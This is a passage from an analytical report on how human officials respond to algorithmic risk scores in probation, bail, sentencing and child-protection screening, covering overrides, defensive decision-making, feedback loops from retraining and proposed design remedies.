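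Lowenkamp, the larger study's second author, also led the development of the tool, so a replication by outsiders would help. But the reasons officers wrote down support the study's conclusion. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool had already counted, most often drug or alcohol problems, so an officer who raised someone's level for one of these reasons was counting it twice.

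Officers also raised levels for reasons that had little to do with danger. They did so for people who wore location monitors or owed fines, apparently because those cases took more work. Cohen and colleagues found location monitoring in 13 per cent of discretionary overrides and financial penalties in 10 per cent. An officer may want the official level to reflect the hours a case takes, which would push levels up even in an office where nobody feared blame.

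The federal courts have since changed the policy on sex offences. Officers must now finish the background investigation before they assign a level, instead of starting at the highest level and working down. The study's data end before the change, so they don't show whether it reduced the number of upward overrides.

### Georgia's officers moved people both ways

Georgia scores people on parole from 1 to 10. The recommended supervision is standard for scores of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised, the strictest level, for 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015, concentrating on 8,352 whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers overrode about a quarter of these recommendations, a much higher rate than in the federal system.

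Officers probably moved more people down (1,254) than up (941). These figures come from the paper's breakdown by recommended level. Its summary table reverses them, but the averages in that table work out only with the breakdown's figures. Among people recommended for the middle level, who could be moved either way, officers moved 13 per cent up and 21 per cent down.

Workload may explain part of the contrast with the federal officers. A parole officer with too many people at the stricter supervision levels has to move some of them to a lower level to find time for the rest. But this is a guess, and the two systems also differ in their tools, their rules and the people they supervise.

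Over three years, the rearrest rate for people whose scores officers had raised was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than for people whose officers followed the score, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. The rate for people whose scores officers had lowered was not clearly different from the rate where officers followed the score.

If these effects are real, they are evidence that officers don't raise people only to protect themselves. An officer who only wanted a defensible file would raise anyone whose crime sounded alarming, and much of the extra supervision would be wasted. He also wouldn't lower a fifth of the people he was free to move either way. But, as with Northampton's child-protection supervisors, good results don't rule out fear as the motive.

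#### Can the Georgia study show cause and effect?

Assamidanov and Powell write that people were assigned to officers by chance, which would be a strong basis for a study. Suppose two officers each receive 100 people at random, and one raises the scores of 20 while the other raises the scores of 10. If 60 of the first officer's people and 61 of the second's are later rearrested, the ten extra overrides seem to have prevented one rearrest, which is a 10-percentage-point drop in the chance of rearrest per override. A study would need many pairs of officers to rule out luck, but officers choosing unusual people to raise would not bias the result, because the comparison is between whole caseloads.

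The analysis compares people whose scores officers raised with people whose scores they did not, adjusting for recorded differences such as age and criminal history. It does not include each officer's tendency to override, so random assignment does not remove the main problem, which is that officers chose whose scores to raise.

Comparing people on either side of a cut-off, with scores of 5 and 6, could show the effect of a stricter recommendation. It couldn't show the effect of overriding a recommendation, because officers chose which people with a score of 5 to raise.

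Assamidanov and Powell reply that this choice should make their estimate too cautious. Officers presumably move up people they expect to reoffend, so a lower rearrest rate among those people would understate the benefit of supervision. Their own figures cast doubt on this. People moved up averaged 1.3 arrests for violence, compared with 0.9 for those whose officers followed the score, and had served longer prison terms. But they also had fewer felony arrests overall and fewer arrests for drugs and property crime, and they were about a year older. The officers may have chosen people based on how serious a new crime would be rather than how likely it was. Such people could have a lower rearrest rate even if supervision had no effect.

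Even in a study that used officer assignment properly, the effect of an officer's strictness would be hard to isolate. A strict officer may also order more drug tests or be quicker to call the police, and the rearrest rate of the people he supervises would reflect all of it. *Parole Early Release* reports that in Pennsylvania the level of supervision, the special conditions and the officer are each assigned separately and more or less by chance, so a researcher can tell their effects apart.

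The lowest Georgia estimate, 5.2 points, also adjusts for what happened during supervision. Those events may result from the override, so adjusting for them could hide part of the override's effect or introduce a new error. The study is an October 2023 working paper, and Powell directs planning for the agency whose officers it assesses. It shows well enough that officers use overrides for leniency, but its claim that their strictness prevents crime needs a better test.

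### Other places, other directions

Cohen and colleagues review Canadian studies that differ on whether staff mostly raise or lower scores. Among young people, staff overrode the score for 74 per cent of those with sexual offences and 42 per cent of the others, and every override was upward. But in a sample of 3,646 adults on probation or released from custody, staff lowered the risk level for 144 people and raised it for 93. The new levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones in that sample too, so the loss of accuracy isn't limited to officers who tend to be strict.

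Prison officials in Catalonia have used a tool that predicts reoffending for about 15 years in the process leading to a parole petition. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than the officials. When officials disagree with it, they will therefore more often want a stricter outcome, though they may not always act on that.

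### What officers say about blame

Override records show what officers did, but they may not show all of the officers' reasons, because a manager or lawyer may read the file later. Interviews can draw out the reasons officers would not write down. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight places, mostly in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, score their risk and recommend release or detention to the judge.

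Some officers spoke openly about blame. One would not recommend release for people charged with child sex offences because of the "optics", even though many had no record. Another described a rape case in which the tool recommended release. He would recommend against release so that a later crime could not "come back on" his office. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," he said, which would leave the judge with the risk if the man was released.

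One agency found a way to avoid blame without overriding the score. After prosecutors made officers feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations, the agency began printing a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the opinion of anyone on the staff. The officers evidently saw the score as something they could be blamed for rather than as protection from blame.

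Some strict overrides had motives other than fear for a career. Several officers thought people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home. One said that a homeless daily heroin user with no family would end up "right back here or dead" if she let him out. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so this officer was pursuing a different aim, not misjudging the same risk. Another officer worried about a first-time defendant charged with arson because he could learn so little from an empty record. He kept the recommendation to release but attached a plan for the defendant to follow.

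Managers limit overrides less than the rules imply. Virginia tells officers not to override more than 15 per cent of recommendations. Some officers get around this limit by following the recommendation on the form and writing a paragraph of "aggravating" circumstances for the judge. State officials questioned one officer who overrode recommendations very often, but never punished him.

Officers can also change a score through the answers they enter, which the records don't show as an override. One officer told Riley that a defendant had to work 20 hours a week to count as employed, while another in the same office said 30. A third said that when a defendant was just short of a recommendation for release, he would change the answers on work or drug history to see what happened, and sometimes kept the change if he thought it legitimate.

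This hidden discretion makes the federal figures harder to interpret. An officer who wants to be strict risks little by filing an override, since the written reason will look prudent if anything goes wrong. One who wants to be lenient may prefer to score a doubtful item in the person's favor, so that no override is recorded. If many do, the recorded overrides exaggerate how strict officers are. Riley's interviews show that officers adjust answers, but not how often or whether the changes mostly raise or lower scores.

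Other probation officers fill in risk assessments as required but rarely use the scores to decide how to manage a case. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, cite two studies that found this, a national survey of community corrections staff and a study based on interviews and observation. An office where this happens would have a low override rate, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that officers trust the tool.

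### What closer supervision costs a low-risk person

A needless upward override can subject a low-risk person to closer supervision, even if it doesn't immediately put them in jail. In the 2016 federal study, low-risk people whom officers had moved to the highest level had 3.1 contacts a month, compared with 1.1 for low-risk people whose scores were not overridden. Contacts with other people about them, such as employers and relatives, were also more frequent, at 1.4 a month compared with 0.3. Someone who has just found a job may not want their probation officer to talk to their manager.

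More meetings also mean more chances to fail. Suppose someone misses one meeting in ten. At 0.7 meetings a month, the low-risk rate, he will miss about one a year. At 1.8 a month, the rate for low-risk people moved to the top level, he will miss about two, although he is no less reliable. The second absence may lead the officer to report him, and the report will make him look riskier at his next assessment.

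Such reports are common. In Washington, DC, officers reported alleged violations by 29 per cent of everyone they supervised in the 2025 financial year, and 8.9 per cent had their supervision revoked, which can mean prison, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) of CSOSA, the federal agency that supervises them. About 45 per cent of the people under supervision were at the highest risk levels, but the violation and revocation figures combine all risk levels, so they don't show how many violations came to light only because an officer was watching more closely.

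Some people benefit from the extra attention. In the 2016 study, more than half of the low-risk people with overrides received treatment through the probation office, compared with a tenth of other low-risk people. Most of those treated were sex offenders, in treatment for that reason, and some of them may have needed it. But an officer can arrange treatment without tripling the number of contacts.

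Overriding scores upward also takes officers' time away from the rest of the caseload. In the study, 1,271 low-risk people were supervised at the highest level, each with two extra contacts a month. Those roughly 2,500 contacts a month would be enough to supervise about 770 people whom the score rated high-risk.

Recent federal experience suggests that officers can supervise some people less closely without an obvious rise in crime. In March 2020 the federal courts extended their lighter supervision standards to people in the lower part of the low/moderate risk category, excluding sex offenders and people with serious violent records. *An Overview of the Expansion of Low-Risk Supervision Standards* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2023) reports that 8 per cent of people who met the new criteria and started supervision in 2017 were arrested again within a year, compared with 6 per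 cent of those who started in 2021. *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* (Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier policy for low-risk people.

The 2020 change is a weak test, though, because it coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted supervision for everyone. It also changed officers' behaviour only modestly. In 2021, in-person contacts fell by 15 per cent for the newly eligible group and by 3 to 6 per cent for the other risk groups. The analysis left out everyone with an override, so it provides no direct evidence about the people whom officers had chosen to watch more closely than the score advised.

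## Do the effects fade, persist or ratchet up over time?

Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old bail decisions within a few years of the 2011 law, and Virginia's judges responded less to their sentencing tool after its first two years. But hotline screeners in Allegheny County followed their tool's scores more closely in its third year than in its first two. The researchers found no clear ratchet in any of these places, though they were not looking for one.

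### Telling a ratchet from ordinary learning

The ratchet hypothesis is that officials become stricter after a bad outcome or a high score and do not become more lenient again after good outcomes. Suppose a judge detains 20 of every 100 defendants, then starts detaining 26 after someone she released kills a person. If she is back at 20 a year later, the effect has faded. If she is still at 26, it has persisted. If she goes up to 31 after another killing and stays there, her strictness is ratcheting up.

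A judge can react strongly to one crime without becoming stricter in the long run. If 2 per cent of released defendants commit a serious crime, each crime should affect the judge's view much more than each uneventful release, because crimes are much rarer. But the 49 uneventful releases for every crime should together cancel out its effect. A judge who learned equally well from both would stay about as strict as before, as long as the crime rate stayed the same. Under the ratchet hypothesis, judges become stricter over the years even if defendants become no more dangerous.

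One reason to expect this is that judges see how people behave on release only if they release them. A judge who goes from 20 detentions to 26 never finds out how the extra six people would have behaved if released, so she sees fewer of the uneventful releases that might have changed her mind.

Strictness could build up in an official's habits, in a person's file, in an agency's rules or in the data used to train the next model. Each of these needs its own evidence, because one can change without the others. For example, a court could replace its strictest judges and still use software trained on their decisions.

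### Judges who returned to old habits

Megan Stevenson followed Kentucky's bail decisions for longer than Albright did, in a study of more than a million criminal cases called *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the reporter that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

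The law had a smaller effect on who left jail before trial, probably because many defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the release rate rose from 63 to 67 per cent, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law.

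That last result is the closest thing to a ratchet in the Kentucky data, because an effect that only fades should return to the old level and stop there. But the result may have other causes. Kentucky switched to a different tool in July 2013, and the law's rule on police citations may have left the courts with a more serious mix of defendants. If judges had become stricter in general, the share of defendants released without money bail should also have fallen below its old level, but it was still above that level in 2016.

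Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime by released defendants increased after the law. Judges may have returned to their earlier habits because they saw these problems among defendants they had released, or because the new recommendation had become routine. Researchers could test the first explanation by checking whether the judges whose released defendants missed court or committed crimes were the first to return to their earlier habits.

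A statewide average may also fall even if no judge changes behaviour. Some Kentucky judges released more than 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. If a few lenient judges retired and stricter ones replaced them, the average would fall as if judges had returned to their old habits.

In Virginia, the best measure of the tool's influence is the jump in sentence severity just above the cut-off for recommending diversion. Stevenson and Doleac estimated this jump for overlapping two-year periods. It was largest in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, the first two years of statewide use. It was smaller in the period starting one year later, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. Any effect that remained was probably smaller.

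Judges also became less likely to follow the recommendation. They diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35 to 40 per cent by 2017. The earliest figures come from a pilot with a different version of the tool, and the state revised the tool again in 2013, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges paid more attention to the tool when it was new and training sessions reminded them to use it, or that they tried it and did not find it useful. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it. In a statewide survey, only half said they always or almost always considered its results, and one judge likened using it to going to a psychic.

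In 2009, the state legislature began to consider judges' compliance with the sentencing guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them. This gave judges no extra reason to divert anyone, because the ordinary jail or prison sentence also complied.

The effects that faded in Kentucky, in Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders and in the Texas county where the change lasted two months were mostly increases in leniency. As they faded, decisions became stricter, which a ratchet toward strictness would also produce. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the effects of strict advice fade as quickly. If lenient advice stopped affecting decisions after two years and strict advice after ten, an agency that gave both would become stricter even though neither effect grew.

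The best evidence that strictness can fade comes from elections. Bail judges who became stricter before a vote went back to their usual decisions soon after it. But the pressure of an election ends on a known date, whereas a judge who released a defendant who then killed someone may worry about it happening again for the rest of her career.

### Screeners who never worked without the score

A tool could gain influence even if no official changed their behavior, because staff who learned the job without it would gradually leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* compared three groups of screeners at Allegheny County's hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven senior screeners worked there before the tool arrived, 16 junior screeners joined afterwards, and 49 others filled in or worked for shorter periods.

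After adjusting for details of the case, each extra point on the 20-point score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point increase in the chance that a senior screener would order an investigation, and a 1.1 percentage point increase for a junior screener. A family with a score of 20 was therefore more likely to be investigated than a similar family with a score of 1, by about 15 percentage points with a senior screener and 21 with a junior one.

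Because of this difference, turnover alone could raise reliance on the score. Senior screeners handled 54 per cent of the calls that went to these two groups. If junior screeners replaced all of them and behaved like the current junior screeners, the average rise per point of score would go from about 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points. This could happen fairly quickly, since US child-welfare caseworkers have spent less than two years in their jobs on average, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*.

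But turnover in Allegheny would tend to make screening less strict, even as reliance on the score grew, because senior screeners were more likely to order an investigation at every score. At a score of 13, about the average, the gap was around 6 percentage points after the same adjustments. Replacing the senior screeners would therefore lead to about 3 fewer investigations for every 100 calls the two groups handled.

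This forecast assumes that junior screeners will not change. They may rely on the score because they never learned to work without it, and the habit could then last their whole careers. But they may also rely on it because they are new, and start to work more like their senior colleagues after a few years. The study compared the groups over the same three years, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap in strictness. However, the groups' cases had nearly identical average scores.

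In the same study, junior screeners, who had learned the job with the tool, were as good as senior ones at sending a family for investigation when the software fault had made its score too low. Both groups sent these families for investigation about 14 or 15 percentage points more often than similar families with correct scores. The junior screeners may have learned to check the records from senior colleagues, who were still taking two calls in five. If so, the skill could disappear once those colleagues have all left.

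Allegheny's screeners as a whole show no sign of the fading seen in Virginia. Up to July 2018, each extra point of score was associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, after adjusting for the fault and for details of the case. From February to December 2019, after the county had repaired the fault, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. These figures cover only calls about black and white children. Screeners may have come to trust the tool, or the corrected scores may have agreed better with what they were already reading in the files, in which case they would seem to follow the score more closely without giving it any more weight.

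The difference may be partly because Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring calls, while a Virginia judge could ignore a ticked box for 15 years without being asked why.

### Can a person's risk level come back down?

Closer supervision uncovers more violations, which go into a person's file. His risk level could therefore rise with each reassessment, even if he behaved no worse than people nobody was watching.

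Risk levels in the US federal probation system do come down, however. Cohen, Lowenkamp and VanBenschoten followed 64,716 people under supervision who had more than one assessment, and found that many of those who started at the highest levels had moved to a lower one by the second. In a smaller study of 21,152 people whose supervision began between May 2010 and October 2013, Cohen and VanBenschoten (2014) found the same. They called it *Does the Risk of Recidivism for Supervised Offenders Improve Over Time?*

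These studies rule out risk scores that only ever get worse, but scores could still rise more easily than they fall. Someone at the top level can only stay there or move down, so some falls are inevitable. Many people are also first assessed soon after leaving prison, when they have no job or settled home. Their scores would tend to improve later even if the system were slow to reward good behaviour. A fairer test would check whether a year without trouble lowers the level of people in the middle, who can move either way, as reliably as a violation raises it.

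Some of this imbalance can come from the items in a score. A point for unemployment disappears when the person finds work, but a count of past arrests can only go up. The more a tool relies on criminal history, the harder it is for someone to lower their score.

Changes in risk level did help predict reoffending. Cohen and colleagues found that among people who started above the lowest level, those who moved down were less likely to be arrested again than those who stayed at the same level or moved up. For people already at the lowest level, a further fall in the score made no difference. Results were similar for PATTERN, the tool federal prisons use to predict reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the Department of Justice, studied a group of prisoners from fiscal year 2019 and found that those whose risk level fell during their sentence reoffended least, while those whose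 level rose reoffended most. Prisoners' scores changed by more than ageing alone could explain.

On probation, part of this pattern could be self-fulfilling, because officers watch people more closely after their level rises and may catch them more often. In the federal data on overrides, people had more contacts with officers after an upward override but not more arrests, which suggests that this effect is small.

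An officer who overrides the score to raise someone's level may keep the higher level even after the score improves. The reassessment studies don't establish whether this happens. The large study of federal overrides looked only at first assessments, so it doesn't show whether officers later withdrew them. To lower the level again, an officer who raised it after reading about a man's crime would have to decide that the crime no longer mattered, and sign that decision.

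Ending supervision early reduces it the most. Cohen (2024) examined 296,023 federal cases that closed successfully between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, some early and some on schedule. A person's risk was only moderately related to early release. The length of the original term and the district that handled the case mattered more. Early release did not threaten public safety, but courts had chosen whom to release, so this does not show that everyone could safely finish early. Two people with equally good records may therefore leave supervision at different times because they live in different districts. In a district that rarely ends supervision early, good behaviour does less to undo an earlier judgement that someone was dangerous.

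### Do agencies only tighten their rules?

After each scandal, an agency could lower the score at which staff must act and never raise it again, so that strictness ratchets up over time. The immigration agency made its tool stricter twice, removing bond from the tool's recommendations in 2015 and release in 2017. But an agency whose leaders wanted more detention would have made the same changes without any bad outcome to prompt them.

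Other governments have made their rules more lenient. Kentucky did so with a 2011 law, and the federal courts did so in 2020 when they decided to supervise more people lightly. In July 2004 Virginia raised its cut-off for diversion by three points, so that people with slightly higher scores could qualify, but the change affected too few offenders for Stevenson and Doleac to measure its results.

All three governments had reasons to ease off that most child-protection agencies lack. Kentucky and Virginia wanted to free jail or prison space, and federal probation officers had limited time. A needless investigation takes up some of an agency's staff time, but the family bears most of the burden. If rules ratchet up anywhere, they are therefore more likely to do so in child protection than in sentencing.

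A few examples cannot settle the question. If each change to an agency's cut-off were equally likely to tighten or loosen it, five changes in a row would all tighten it about once in 32 times. Among several hundred agencies, some would have exactly that history, and journalists would write about those. To settle it, researchers would have to choose the agencies before looking at their histories and record what prompted each change.

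### When a model learns from its own effects

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how past decisions and their outcomes become the data for new models, which then inform later decisions. This could create a feedback loop in child protection, where the tools in Allegheny and Colorado predict whether the agency will remove a child. If a high score leads staff to remove more children, those removals will look like correct predictions and become training data for the next model.

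In an invented example, a county has 4,000 reported children from families with long government records and 4,000 from families with short ones. Without a model, staff would remove 400 children from the first group and 240 from the second, an average of 320 per group. The county trains a model on those decisions, so the model predicts 400 and 240 removals. Suppose that staff who see its scores move each group's removals further from 320, by half the distance between the prediction and 320. They now remove 400 + ½ × (400 − 320) = 440 children from the first group and 240 − ½ × (320 − 240) = 200 from the second.

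The county then trains a second model on the new decisions and later a third, while the children's real danger never changes.

| Model in use | Removed, long records | Removed, short records | Total | Total if staff ignore low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 240 | 640 | 640 |
| First | 440 | 200 | 640 | 680 |
| Second | 460 | 180 | 640 | 700 |
| Third | 470 | 170 | 640 | 710 |

If staff respond equally to high and low scores, the total stays at 640. The loop widens the gap between the groups but doesn't make the county stricter overall. Fear of blame might instead lead staff to remove more children because of high scores but not fewer because of low ones. The last column shows this case, and the total rises with each model. So in this example, retraining makes the county stricter only if staff already use the scores too cautiously.

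The increases shrink each time, and the total in the last column would level off at 720. If staff moved the full distance instead of half, removals from the first group would rise by 80 with every new model until no children were left to remove. The danger therefore depends on how strongly staff react, which a trial can measure.

An ordinary accuracy check would miss the problem. The third model predicts 460 removals from the first group and the county makes 470, so the model looks very accurate, even though 70 of the children removed would have stayed at home if staff had never seen a score.

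If the county in this example stopped showing scores, removals would return to 640. The loop becomes a ratchet only if its effects outlast the scores. That could happen if a removal stayed on the family's record and made staff more suspicious at the next report, or if a manager came to treat the higher number of removals as normal.

Researchers have evidence for one part of this loop. Showing scores led to more foster placements of high-risk children in Northampton County, though not to more investigations of them in Colorado. But none of the studies of Allegheny, Colorado or Northampton described here followed a model through retraining to see whether the removals it had caused raised later scores, so the full loop in child protection is a plausible risk but not an established one.

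Allegheny's design may weaken the loop a little. During the years that *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* covers, the score was based on the higher of two predictions, one for removal and one for another report to the hotline. The county decides on removals, but teachers, doctors and neighbours make most reports, so reports are a more independent sign of trouble, unless an investigation has made those people more watchful.

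Feedback can also enter through the information that staff record. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examined 2,000 cases scored with a form from Washington State. More than 30 states adopted that form, and developers have since used its data in more complex tools. One of the strongest predictors of a high overall risk rating was the caseworker's opinion of how well the parents cooperated with the agency. A mother who resents a needless investigation may cooperate less with the next caseworker, who then rates her as higher risk. A model trained on those ratings would count the effect of the first investigation as part of the mother's own risk.

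That sequence is a hypothesis that the study did not test. The mistakes it found went in both directions. When case notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers had marked "no risk" for that item on the form 31.5 per cent of the time. When notes described a child as having no difficulty protecting themselves, the form showed at least a moderate risk 45 per cent of the time. Such errors make a model less reliable, but not necessarily stricter.

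The loop works differently in criminal justice, where jailing someone removes him from the data rather than counting as a crime. Virginia built its tool using data on 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had avoided jail or had recently left it. Someone in prison has little chance to reoffend, so developers must leave him out or wait until his release, when he is older and prison may have changed him. If judges always jailed a certain kind of offender, later models would have no data showing that such people were safe to release.

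Stevenson and Doleac checked whether this gap had spoiled Virginia's tool. They looked at offenders on the borderline of a prison sentence, some of whom went to prison only because of a small difference in guideline points. Prison prevented more new charges among high-scoring offenders than among low-scoring ones, and the difference in risk between the top and bottom thirds was about 13 percentage points. So the tool could still rank people whom judges often imprisoned by risk. The result doesn't cover people whom judges nearly always imprison, because the comparison requires some of them to go free.

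### How long would a study have to run?

To find a ratchet in officials' habits, researchers would need to follow individual officials for several years before and after a bad outcome, and compare them with colleagues who had similar cases but no bad outcome. They would also need to compare defendants or families with the same scores, to avoid mistaking a change in the caseload for a change in the official.

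Researchers would need many cases to measure how long even a large effect lasts. Suppose judges detain 20 per cent of defendants normally and 26 per cent after a bad outcome. Researchers would need almost 800 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. To detect a rise half as large a year later, they would need about 2,900 in each group. The bail judges in the election study each heard around 260 cases a year, so researchers would need at least 11 judges with a bad outcome and 11 without. They would in fact need more, because decisions by the same judge tend to resemble one another. It might take many years for 11 judges in one city to each release a defendant who then commits a killing or similar crime, so researchers would probably have to combine several cities.

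Researchers need more than two assessments of the same person to tell whether levels ratchet up in individual files. The second can show that the person's assigned level has gone up, but only a third or fourth can show whether it comes down again after a year without incident. Federal probation already reassesses people, so its records could provide this test if researchers also tracked when officers added and withdrew overrides.

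To learn whether the rules ratchet up, researchers mainly need a dated list of every change to a tool's cut-offs and recommendations. Virginia's sentencing commission has kept such a list since at least 1995. With two or three decades of similar records from dozens of agencies, researchers could see whether cut-offs tighten after scandals and stay tight.

The training-data loop would take longest to observe in child protection. If a model predicts removal within two years, researchers cannot retrain it on the decisions it influenced until they have two years of outcomes, and the new model's full effects take another two years to appear. Studying one round would take more than four years, and the agency would have to hide the score in a random share of cases throughout, to show how many children staff would have removed without it. The Colorado trial hid scores this way but ended after 16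 months, and the Northampton trial lasted 14 months.

None of the trials and natural experiments described here tested for any of the four forms in this way. The evidence of fading in Kentucky and Virginia is real, but it concerns judges who could ignore a recommendation with few consequences. We can infer much less from it about a screener who needs a supervisor's signature to close a call, or about a parent whose file will remain after that screener leaves.

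## Which rules and designs make decisions less defensive?

A decision is defensive when an official makes it mainly to avoid blame. The best evidence that a rule can make such decisions less common comes from Kentucky, where judges set money bail less often after the legislature openly recommended release in a 2011 law. Most other proposals are plausible but have had little or no testing in real agencies. One is already in use among federal probation officers, who must give reasons and get approval to override a risk score in either direction. Almost all their overrides still move people to a higher risk level.

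The table shows how far the studies described here have tested each proposal.

| Proposal | Evidence from real agencies |
|---|---|
| Show a score without a recommendation | Trials compared it with no score, but not with a score plus a recommendation |
| Recommend an action only in some cases | Kentucky and Virginia recommended only leniency; an online experiment tried silence in uncertain cases |
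| Display the score's uncertainty | None |
| Set the cut-off openly | Kentucky, before and after its law |
| Demand reasons and approval in both directions | Federal probation does this, but nobody compared it with another rule |
| Record a first judgment before showing the score | None |
| Audit needless strictness | None |
| Hide the outcome from reviewers | None |
| Make officials aware of automation bias | None, only laboratory experiments |

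### Scores without recommendations

A recommendation based on a risk score gives no new information to an official who can see the full score. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, officials face an extra penalty if they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong, so adding one in this case only distorts their decisions. The simplest remedy is to show the score without a recommendation.

In the Colorado child-protection trial, staff saw a risk score without a recommendation, and they did not investigate more high-scoring families. But no group saw both a score and a recommendation, so the trial can't show that leaving out the recommendation caused this result.

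Officials are probably less willing to be lenient when they can't point to a recommendation to defend their decision. Kentucky's judges became more lenient only when the state recommended it, although many already knew defendants' risk categories.

An agency could instead recommend leniency in low-risk cases and make no recommendation in the rest. Kentucky did this, and its judges did not become harsher with high-risk defendants. But in Virginia, where judges got the scores and recommendations together, sentences rose for people with high scores. If most forms have a ticked box recommending leniency, an official may take an empty box as a warning.

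### Withholding advice in uncertain cases

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a tool give no recommendation when its recommendation would be least certain. In their earlier example, where the official and the tool each have a clue between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.188 per case if the tool always recommends either strictness or leniency. The loss rises to 0.195 if the official is afraid to go against a recommendation to be strict.

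If the tool instead recommends leniency when its clue is in the lowest third, strictness when it is in the highest third, and makes no recommendation in between, the average loss falls to 0.125 without fear of blame and 0.128 with it. Most of this improvement is unrelated to blame and occurs because three possible messages, counting silence, give the official more information than two. The part of the loss that comes from fear was already small, and it falls by more than half.

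It is harder to see how hiding a score could help, since hiding it takes information away. In another of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the chance of harm is the average of the two clues and both mistakes are equally bad, so the official should be strict when the chance is above 50 per cent. Suppose the official treats any score based on a clue above 0.5 as a warning, and expects 1.5 times as much blame if they ignore a warning and harm follows. After a warning, they will be strict when the chance of harm is above 40 per cent. The table shows how high the official's own clue must be before they are strict.

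| Tool's clue | Best cut-off | Score shown, official fears ignoring a warning | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Always strict | 0.50 |

When the tool's clue is 0.55, fear of blame moves the official's cut-off 0.20 away from the best one, while hiding the score moves it only 0.05. When the clue is 0.90, hiding the score does far more harm than fear. An agency that withholds scores should therefore withhold only those in the middle range.

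This result assumes that officials face no extra blame when the tool shows them no score. But a withheld score may still be stored in the agency's database, where a lawyer could find it after a child's death. The agency would then have to explain why it kept the score from its own staff.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested selective advice in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They could see which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications.

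| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess, every time | 76.2% |
| The best guess, withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants, every time | 81.6% |
| The same design, withheld for two of the five types | 80.1% |

Withholding the ordinary advice helped a little, but the most successful design always gave advice. That advice was designed to be best for the applicants participants were unsure about, without regard to the engineers, whom participants could already judge correctly. Withholding some of it made no clear difference, although it should have helped a perfectly rational participant, perhaps because the rule was harder to understand. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong.

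Nobody in the game faced blame, and both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so the experiment does not show that selective advice reduces defensiveness. It does suggest that a tool should focus its advice on the cases officials get wrong. A bail court would struggle to identify those cases, because it never learns how the people it jailed would have behaved if released. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest varying recommendations at random to learn which ones improve outcomes.

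### Showing how uncertain a score is

A screen could show a risk score with a range, such as "12 per cent, probably between 7 and 20", instead of "12 per cent" alone. The range might make officials more willing to trust strong evidence of their own, and give them something to cite if they override the score. But a defensive official might look only at the 20. An official who just wanted to minimise harm would act on the average chance, and use the range only to decide how much weight to give the score against other evidence.

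The closest field evidence comes from a college admissions experiment that varied the score without displaying its uncertainty. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models for a selective US university, one trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. They got no recommendation and did not know which model had produced the score.

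When the two scores differed, they were about two steps apart on average. The university admitted 4.4 per cent of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. That is probably right on average, but the data are also compatible with the higher score raising the admission rate by about 1.1 percentage points, or a quarter more admissions in this group.

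Telling officials that a score is uncertain won't change much if they barely respond to the score. It could matter more where they do respond, as supervisors in Northampton County did. Officials there also have more to fear from a mistake than college admissions officers, who don't face a scandal when a student they admitted does badly.

### Taking responsibility for the cut-off

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that turning a prediction into a recommendation requires "normative policy judgments" about how much risk to accept. The people who build the tool sometimes make those judgments alone.

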